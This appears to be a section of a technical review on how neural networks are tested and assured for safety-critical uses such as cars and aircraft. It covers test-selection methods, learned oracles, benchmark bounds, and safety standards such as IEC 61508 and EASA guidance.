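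In the survey by Hu and colleagues, 85 of the 90 papers considered only classification. Of the 46 papers on finding failures, 27 used only test data split off from the same dataset as the training data. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 26 papers on choosing which inputs to label, of which 23 used images, two used text and one used Android apps. Eleven of the 26 included inputs altered to fool the network, but only two used data that had changed naturally, and none tested a change in the mix of categories.

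*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018. It found little work on making tests repeatable, and no paper that focused on defining the test configuration precisely.

### What such a study can claim

Researchers may use the same experiment to claim that a method works at all, that it beats another method on the data tested, or that a deployed system is reliable, although each claim needs different evidence.

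A method works at all if it does clearly better than chance on at least one dataset with trustworthy labels. SelfChecker, an oracle that looks for disagreement between a network's inner layers and its answer, meets this standard. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that made 1,955 errors in 10,000 images. SelfChecker flagged 64% of the errors and 3% of the correct outputs, whereas random flagging would have flagged about the same share of each.

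To show that one method beats another, researchers have to give both the same networks, inputs and number of labels. They should also choose the measure of success in advance, because the result can depend on it. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of selecting inputs. One of them, *distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA), uses neuron values to find inputs that lie far from the training examples of the class the network chose and close to those of another class. With one film-review classifier, DSA found 123 failures in an average of 125 selected reviews. Another method, DAT, which mixes uncertain inputs with random unfamiliar ones, found about 35, but its failures were more varied. When the researchers grouped similar failures together, they got an average of 7.5 groups for DAT and two for DSA.

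Testing on a large number of images can also give false certainty. SelfChecker's 64% has a 95% interval of about 62% to 66%, but this accounts only for chance in which images were tested, and all the errors came from one network. In Guerriero and colleagues' experiments, SelfChecker caught 81% of errors and flagged 29% of correct outputs, averaged over three CIFAR-10 classifiers. A claim about networks in general therefore needs tests on many networks, and on many datasets if it also covers different tasks. In a study with three datasets, a given method has a one in eight chance of beating an equally good one on all three.

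To support a claim that a deployed system is reliable, an assessor needs enough verdicts on that system, for inputs that follow its operational profile, to support the required limit. A comparison of methods does not provide this, because even the best of 15 methods may miss a third of the failures.

### The ceiling on 10,000 images

MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images. If a network classified all of them correctly, the zero-failure bound on its failure probability would be about 3 × 10^−4 with 95% confidence, or one in 3,300. A detector that failed at this rate while processing ten images a second would give about 11 wrong outputs an hour. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test images, which for MNIST means digits written by American census workers and high-school students.

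Wrong labels make even this bound too optimistic. Northcutt and colleagues found that at least 0.15% of MNIST's 10,000 test labels are wrong. A network that matched every label would give about 15 wrong answers, so its true failure rate on these images would be five times the bound.

The calculation also assumes that the developers chose the network before the test. But many researchers have tried designs on the same images and published the ones that did best. This makes a lucky perfect score more likely, as do repeated attempts at a reliability test.

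### New images, lower scores

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether years of reuse had made benchmark scores misleading. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, which would be surprising if they had merely adapted to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected, leaving about 3.6 of 11.7 points unexplained.

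The retest therefore supports comparisons between models much better than any single score. Even people trying to reproduce the original mix of images shifted the measured accuracy by several points. That shift is more than 100 times the 0.03% bound that 10,000 perfect results would give.

Larger changes in the data have larger effects. Zhang and colleagues mixed original test data with an equal amount of data from other sources and reported each network's accuracy on the mixture. The last column below is calculated from those results, assuming that accuracy on the original half stayed the same.

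| Task | New data | Failure rate, original data | Failure rate, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Another collection of handwriting | 1.3% | 13% |
| Malicious Android apps | Apps from 2018 instead of 2017 | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Malicious Android apps | Another collection of apps | 0.8% | 30% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | Customer reviews | 12% | 30% |

For Android apps, failures became more than eight times as common after a single year. The ranking of the selection methods was much more stable. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the ranking between kinds of shift and conclude that testers need not switch methods when the data shift. But the ranking did change between tasks, most clearly for neuron coverage.

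### The dispute over neuron coverage

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. Pei and colleagues introduced it in DeepXplore by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. If inactive neurons can hide untested behaviour, tests that activate more neurons should find more failures.

In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues challenged this idea, finding that generating tests for higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected failures and less natural inputs. Hu and colleagues describe two other comparisons in which scores based on a network's uncertainty found more failures than neuron coverage did and also outperformed surprise adequacy, the family of methods that includes DSA. But in Zhang and colleagues' classification experiments, DSA found 105 failures in an average of 125 inputs, and the best uncertainty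 score found 59.

Small benchmark experiments also give conflicting results for neuron coverage. For networks that steer a car, inputs chosen for coverage produced 66 failures on average, compared with 38 for inputs chosen at random. For four film-review classifiers on their original test data, inputs chosen for coverage produced about two failures, compared with about 20 for random choice. Testing only one of these tasks would therefore give a misleading picture of how neuron coverage compares with random choice.

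The steering result is weaker than it looks because it averages over 11 tolerances for the steering angle, including zero degrees, at which practically every output counts as a failure. Still, coverage may well help on some tasks, even though the general claim that it finds more failures is false.

### Running a tool on someone else's data

Researchers can check whether a result holds in a new setting only if the software runs there. Pinconschi and colleagues tried this with SelfChecker and with DeepInfer, a tool that works backwards through a network to find conditions its inputs should meet. DeepInfer came with 29 small networks for tabular data, such as loan applications, and SelfChecker came with one image classifier.

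SelfChecker's results on its own data were close to those originally reported. DeepInfer's results matched the reported ones on its diabetes and house price datasets, but not on its bank customer and loan datasets. Some of DeepInfer's scripts left out a branch of the code, and others read stored values from a file.

The choice of test data also affected how accurate the networks appeared. On the loan data supplied with DeepInfer, nine networks were each right in 198 of 200 cases. On a test set that Pinconschi and colleagues prepared from the public version of the data, all nine were right in 67 of 100. The identical scores suggest that the networks may give every applicant the same answer.

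DeepInfer stopped with an error on images and SelfChecker crashed on tabular data, so Pinconschi and colleagues had to modify both tools. Prophecy, which extracts rules from neuron values, handled both kinds of data unchanged. The team used it as an oracle for the first time by having it learn separate rules for correct and wrong outputs.

The table below shows how the tools performed on CIFAR-10. Caught errors and false alarms appear to be swapped in the published counts for DeepInfer and Prophecy, because the counts reported as errors don't add up to the 1,955 errors that the classifier made. The table swaps them back.

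| Tool | Wrong outputs caught (of 1,955) | Correct outputs flagged (of 8,045) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,251 (64%) | 239 (3%) |
| DeepInfer, modified for images | 1,492 (76%) | 3,938 (49%) |
| Prophecy | 186 (10%) | 91 (1%) |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 1,423 (73%) | 1,511 (19%) |

In the published version, DeepInfer flags only 27% of correct outputs and looks about as good as SelfChecker on images. After the swap, it flags nearly half. The counts for tabular data have the same problem, so the paper's conclusion that DeepInfer performs best on average is unreliable. The paper's evidence that the tools are hard to run on new data does not depend on these counts.

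### From photographs to program code

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) examined whether findings from image classifiers hold for 17 language models that classify program code. The models detect clones (two pieces of code that do the same thing), security vulnerabilities, or technical debt (shortcuts that the programmers have admitted to). Each method selected 200 inputs in each of 30 repetitions. Each cell below gives the number of failures found, followed by the typical error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

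| Method | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 41 / 2.5 | 80 / 3.4 | 77 / 3.4 |
| Stratified sampling by confidence | 51 / 4.7 | 92 / 4.4 | 79 / 4.1 |
| Stratified sampling by DSA | 40 / 1.9 | 67 / 2.2 | 77 / 2.9 |
| DeepEST guided by confidence | 76 / 5.6 | 102 / 8.2 | 95 / 8.5 |
| DeepEST guided by DSA | 88 / 5.6 | 119 / 8.3 | 75 / 8.9 |
| KCenterHT with DSA | 40 / 2.1 | 80 / 2.1 | 77 / 3.2 |

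On code, as on images, DeepEST was good at finding failures and poor at estimating accuracy. Other findings did not carry over. Stratified sampling was among the best estimators in the DeepSample experiments on images. On code, it did worse than random sampling in all three tasks when it grouped inputs by the model's confidence, but better when it grouped them by DSA. DeepEST with DSA found the most failures in the clone and technical debt tasks, but slightly fewer than random sampling in the vulnerability task.

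KCenterHT and a similar method gave the best estimates across all budgets. Both come from general statistics and divide the inputs into groups that cover the whole range of scores. Asgari and colleagues know of no earlier work that used either to choose tests for neural networks.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that random sampling was the most accurate estimation method in their classification experiments, with an average error of 1.97 percentage points, compared with 22.68 for DeepEST. But the comparison seems unfair, because DeepEST deliberately selects likely failures and then corrects the estimate for this, and the researchers probably left out the correction. One digit classifier was wrong on 1.32% of images, while about 35 of the 125 images DeepEST selected for it were failures, or 28%. The difference between these two rates is almost exactly the reported error of 26.35 points.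 In the experiments on code, which included the correction, DeepEST's error was 5 to 10 points, which is still worse than random sampling, but by a much smaller margin.

Both studies also used models that failed often. The code models were wrong on 1% to 58% of inputs, so the results provide little evidence about how to estimate a failure rate of one in 10,000 from 200 labels.

### The case for small benchmarks

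Researchers already know the right answers for small benchmarks, almost exactly in a simulator and with few mistakes for MNIST, so they can count an oracle's missed failures and false alarms directly. Known answers also let them spot a study's own mistakes more easily, such as counts that do not match the number of errors a network made.

Experiments on this scale are easy to repeat. Asgari and colleagues ran 43,350 experiments for each number of labels, which would be impossible with cars on a road. Repeating experiments also helps researchers find out why a method fails. Prophecy at first caught only 10% of errors on CIFAR-10, and Pinconschi and colleagues suspected that it had too few wrong outputs to learn from, because the classifier was very accurate on its training images. When they balanced the examples, Prophecy caught 73% of errors, but false alarms also increased.

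A small experiment can also refute a general claim. For example, one clear failure on handwritten digits disproves the claim that an oracle works for any classifier, without an expensive road test. Likewise, an experiment with four film-review classifiers was enough to show that tests with higher neuron coverage do not always find more failures. But such results refute only the general claim. A method that fails on film reviews may still work on road images, and someone would have to test it on them to find out.

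### From a benchmark to a safety claim

To get from a benchmark result to a claim that a system is safe enough, an assessor has to take at least these steps:

1. State the intended use, what counts as a failure in it, and how often failures are acceptable.
2. Check the labels, or whatever else serves as ground truth, against that definition.
3. Measure how many of this system's wrong outputs the oracle catches and how many correct ones it fails, under the conditions of use.
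4. Have an independent team repeat the measurements.
5. Test the system on inputs that follow the operational profile, or reweight the results.
6. Run enough independent tests to support the limit, allowing for the oracle's errors.
7. Convert the failure probability per output into a rate of hazards for the whole system.
8. Decide which changes to the software or its use would invalidate the results, and test again after any of them.

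Pinconschi and colleagues use Prophecy as a new oracle and test it on CIFAR-10 and four small tabular datasets. They name self-driving cars and medical advice among the reasons for the work, but they do not claim that the oracle is ready for such uses, and they conclude that the field needs much more work to get there. As an example, the table shows what a carmaker would still have to do before using Prophecy to score a pedestrian detector.

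| Step | What the CIFAR-10 experiment provides | What the carmaker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use and limit | A wrong category counts as a failure | A definition of a missed pedestrian and an acceptable rate |
| 2. Ground truth | The dataset's recorded labels | Checked labels for road images, since CIFAR-10 has no category for people |
| 3. Oracle errors | 73% of errors caught and 19% false alarms, for one classifier | The same two figures for the detector |
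| 4. Repetition | Public code and data | Results from a second team |
| 5. Profile | Test images from the same dataset as the training images | Road images in the proportions the car will meet |
| 6. Number of tests | 10,000 images | Far more, from separate encounters |
| 7. Hazards | Nothing, because the classifier controls no vehicle | An analysis of the radar, the brakes and runs of missed frames |
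| 8. Changes | Results for one version of one network | New rules after each retraining, because the neuron values change |

The oracle's error rates would already be a serious problem. If the detector failed on one image in 10,000, a million images would contain 100 wrong outputs. At the CIFAR-10 rates, Prophecy would catch 73 of them and raise about 188,000 false alarms. Even after correction, the estimated failure probability would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is 80 times the rate the carmaker wants to measure.

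The 73% may not hold for the detector either, because it comes from a classifier that is wrong on one image in five, and a much better network's rare failures may differ in kind. Rules extracted from neuron values have also been far less reliable on driving images than on handwritten digits.

The carmaker could more realistically use these tools to choose which images people should label. If the CIFAR-10 rates carried over, failures would be about four times as common among the images Prophecy flagged as among randomly chosen ones. They would be about 21 times as common among the images flagged by SelfChecker, which raises far fewer false alarms.

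## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Safety engineers usually start with the harm a system could cause, rather than with a network whose failure rate they measure, as a benchmark tester does. They set a limit on how often a hazard may occur and divide it among the parts of the system, which gives them a requirement for the network.

### From an aircraft's target to a single image

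Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a requirement for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. The derivation has four steps:

1. Rate the hazard. A faulty warning counts as "minor", because the pilot is already watching for signs. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
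2. Allocate the limit with a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can cause a system failure. Missed signs may account for 4 failures in 10,000 flights.
3. Convert this to a limit per sign. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 failures in 10,000.
4. Set the limit per image. The network receives 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

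The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 10%, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. The limit is reached at about 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. The network may thus miss one image in ten, although the system may miss only one sign in 5,000.

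This design has no independent checker. Pai describes it as a single channel, in which the failure of any part disables the whole. The high miss rate is tolerable partly because the pilot is the main safeguard, which allows a loose limit, but mostly because the network processes repeated images. By the same formula, a limit of one in ten million, 2,000 times stricter, would still let the network miss about 4% of images.

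That only works if the misses are independent, which they are not. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At top speed, the aircraft travels about 66 metres during three seconds of reaction time and then braking at 6 m/s², which leaves about 1.2 seconds for all 12 images. Misses will therefore tend to come in runs, as with SMIRK's camera frames. In each row below, the network misses 10% of images overall.

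| How the misses occur | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.005% | A quarter |
| Glare affects 1% of approaches; the network misses 60% of images in glare and 9.5% otherwise | 0.67% | 33 times |
| The network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none | 10% | 500 times |

Pai acknowledges the dependence and replies that the formula only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify on real, dependent images. This defence is fair if the engineers test the limit per sign as well as the limit per image, because a network in the second or third row would meet the 10% requirement and still be far too unreliable.

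Using Hoeffding's inequality, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points. Independent images have to come from separate approaches, so a tester would need to film that many approaches and could instead score each one as a whole. About 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would directly support the limit of 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

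The derivation also assumes that nothing else in view looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai concedes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Checkers and fallbacks

A separate checker can further relax the requirement on a network. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for automated cars in which one channel, often based on machine learning, generates a manoeuvre and a second channel checks it. A selector then accepts the manoeuvre or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk.

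Let p be the chance that the first channel proposes something dangerous, m the chance that the checker accepts a dangerous proposal, and g the chance that the fallback fails when needed. The chance of a dangerous outcome is

p × (m + (1 − m) × g)

If p and m are both 1% and the fallback always works, this is 1 in 10,000. If the fallback also fails 1% of the time, it is almost 2 in 10,000.

The value of m must be estimated from cases in which the first channel was wrong. Suppose the network makes 100 dangerous proposals in 10,000, and the checker makes mistakes in only 1% of all cases but in 30% of the cases where the network is wrong. Even with a perfect fallback, 30 dangerous proposals would get through, rather than the one expected from the 1% rate. Like any two models, the channels may share mistakes, for example because they depend on the same camera. The fallback must also not depend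 on whatever caused the first failure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises developers who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) refers to designs in which safety monitors built with traditional techniques limit what the whole system can do. A monitor that uses no machine learning is less likely to share the network's mistakes, but it can only enforce conditions that somebody can write down.

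There is little evidence of how much duplication helps. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a 1997 analysis by Les Hatton, who found that a vote among three versions of a program was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. Hatton used only the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers, and expected much less benefit than three fully independent versions would give.

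### IEC 61508 and its table of failure-free use

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have based their own standards on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Annex D of part 7 lists how much use without failure would qualify existing software for each level. The annex is informative, so following it is not required to comply with the standard. The table gives the annex's figures for 95% confidence, as reported by Daniels and Tudor.

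| Level | Failure probability per demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 300 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 3,000 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 30,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 300,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 3 billion |

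These are the zero-failure bounds from an earlier section, calculated for the strict end of each band. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives numbers one-tenth as large because it uses the loose end. For SIL 4, 30,000 demands without failure show a failure probability below one in 10,000, which is the upper limit of the band.

Ladkin's main complaint is that Annex D gives non-experts too little information to apply the method properly. The numbers are valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and small differences can matter. In one assessment, a program soon stopped working properly when the assessors jammed satellite navigation signals, although the developer had been certain that it did not depend on them. Records of past use would not have revealed this dependence unless someone had jammed the signal during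 that time.

The tests also have to be independent. Annex D recommends the method for operating systems, but Ladkin considers this use close to infeasible. An operating system keeps information from one moment to the next, so the natural unit of testing is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and the exact sequence of inputs in such a run will almost never recur.

Most importantly, the method assumes a perfect oracle, meaning that somebody noticed every failure, including any that another failure masked.

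People also use the table to claim more than it supports. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for safety functions, which always involve some hardware, but not for software alone. His paper describes 95% confidence as a 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the limit. Bertolino and Strigini's example of the 10,000 programs showed that this is a misreading unless the assessor also has a prior belief.

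### Cars and medical devices

Four standards cover different parts of the safety argument for an automated car. The descriptions in this table follow Salako and Muhammad, and the examples apply them to SMIRK.

| Standard | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from electronic parts that malfunction | The computer running the detector breaks down |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that are inadequate although nothing has broken | The detector misses a woman in the shadow of a hedge |
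| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety arguments for AI components, extending the first two | The developer justifies the choice of training images |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Review of the evidence that an autonomous system is ready for deployment | An assessor looks for gaps in the whole argument |

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether the driver can control it. SMIRK's ghost braking would score worse on control than a missed pedestrian, because the driver cannot counteract it. These ratings together determine a level, which sets how rigorous the development and testing must be and how independent the people who check the work must be. The level does not set a permitted failure probability for the software.

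ISO 26262 also covers software testing and confidence in software tools. But ISO 21448 is more relevant to most of the failures discussed so far, because a network that misses a pedestrian is usually running as its developers built it. ISO 21448 requires design, verification and validation measures for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms, including emergency braking. Some of those measures continue after the car is on sale.

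Guidance for medical devices covers the oracle in more detail, because doctors often disagree about a diagnosis. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep test data independent of training data, use data that represent the intended patients, and base the reference answers on the best available methods while understanding the limitations of those methods. Under more detailed draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in January 2025, developers who use reference answers from clinicians should explain how the clinicians worked, how disagreements were settled, and how much the answers varied. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for the reference answers.

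### Aviation's unfinished rules

Aviation has the most detailed data requirements. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 gives guidance for networks that assist or cooperate with people. Developers must define quality requirements for their data, including accuracy and labelling, and verify that the data meet them. They must keep the test set separate from the training data, though the paper suggests some overlap might be acceptable in less critical uses. They must also show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, convert the network's error rates into probabilities of failure, and monitor the system in service.

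One objective is to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network may perform in use than in development. EASA concedes that the classical bounds are usually too loose for neural networks. The bound it gives depends on the network's *VC dimension*, a measure of how complex a pattern the network can learn. With a VC dimension of one million and a million training images, the bound allows the error rate in use to be up to 83 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA therefore also accepts bounds calculated from test results, as Pai does.

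EASA was already applying its first concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions in 2023, according to its AI plan from that year. General rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025, the agency published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is to apply this framework to individual areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had still not published its responses in September.

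In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. When there is no pilot in the cockpit, targets have to be allocated without the safeguard that made Pai's limit so loose.

An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also late. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, named ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026. The standard does not appear to have been published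 by early December 2026. EUROCAE lists the standard's supporting information as a draft due in June 2027.

### Process evidence and measured failure rates

Standards for ordinary aircraft software rely mainly on *process evidence*, which shows that the developers worked carefully by writing down requirements, tracing them to the code, and reviewing and testing the code. Developers have to do more of this work when a failure could cause more severe harm. DO-178C, the main standard for such software, warns against converting these levels of rigour into failure rates.

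Daniels and Tudor defend this approach. They argue that software does not wear out like a mechanical part, so its failures are not random. A program that counts its own runs in a field that overflows on the 65,536th will pass 65,535 tests in a row and then always fail the next one. A program that mishandles 29 February could run correctly for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Daniels and Tudor would rather see evidence that a program is safe for its intended use before it enters service.

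These are good objections to a careless use of Annex D, but the first hardly applies to a typical image classifier. Pai points out that such a network has no memory of earlier inputs and, once trained, always gives the same output for the same image. The randomness comes from the images it receives, so its failure probability is well defined for a given operational profile. The second objection applies fully, since a detector that passed every test in summer may fail in snow.

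Process evidence is also weaker for a neural network than for ordinary code, because a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. Careful labelling and training make a good network more likely, but they do not show how often it fails. Testing can measure that, within the limits described earlier. The measurement is valid only if the test inputs, the labels and the software version are what the tester believes them to be, and process evidence is needed to establish this.

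Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a level of development rigour and a numerical target for machine learning. This seems right, because each compensates for a weakness in the other.

### Joining them in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues propose one for systems with neural networks. It starts with a claim about the whole system and justifies the acceptable risk by comparing it with, for example, human performance or a similar system without AI. The developers then search systematically for hazards, use fault trees to derive a limit for the network, and support that limit with an estimate of the network's failure probability.

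For the airport sign detector, part of such a case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed sign is a minor failure | Hazard assessment | Process | Pilots start to rely on the warning |
| The system misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 | 15,000 separate approaches without a miss | Measured | Several approaches share the same weather and sign |
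| The approaches represent normal use | Records of airports, weather and time of day | Both | The airline adds airports with different signs |
| The oracle would have noticed a miss | Independent check of a sample of labels | Both | The checkers and labellers overlook the same signs |
| The aircraft carries the network that was tested | Configuration records | Process | An update after the tests |

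The argument is only as strong as its weakest necessary claim. For example, if pilots begin to trust the warning and pay less attention to signs, a missed sign becomes more dangerous and the limit of 2 in 10,000 is too loose, even though the network has not changed. Listing the claims separately makes it easier to see which have no evidence.

### No required accuracy for the oracle

None of these standards and guidelines appears to set a minimum accuracy for the oracle. IEC 61508's table assumes that nobody overlooked any failure, but doesn't require anyone to measure the oracle's accuracy. EASA warns of labelling errors and calls for special attention to labels that serve as ground truth, but lets the developer choose the required quality.

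The guidance that comes closest to a rule for automatic oracles is about tools. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) writes that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs for safety without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A learned oracle that scored a million images by itself would seem to need this qualification, but the paper does not specify how many failures such a tool may miss.

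A developer can still use the target to derive a limit on how many signs labellers can overlook. Pai's network must miss the sign in no more than 10% of images in testing, and the system can tolerate 12.4%. Half of the 2.4-point margin covers sampling error, which leaves 1.2 points for everything else. Images in which labellers overlook the sign drop out of the test. If the network misses the sign in all of those images, they use up the remaining margin once they make up about 1.3% of the images that contain a sign. For comparison, the original labels of the Cityscapes driving dataset omitted 11.1% of visible objects. Labellers may well do better with large airport signs, and since the signs do not move, a survey of their positions could provide an independent check.
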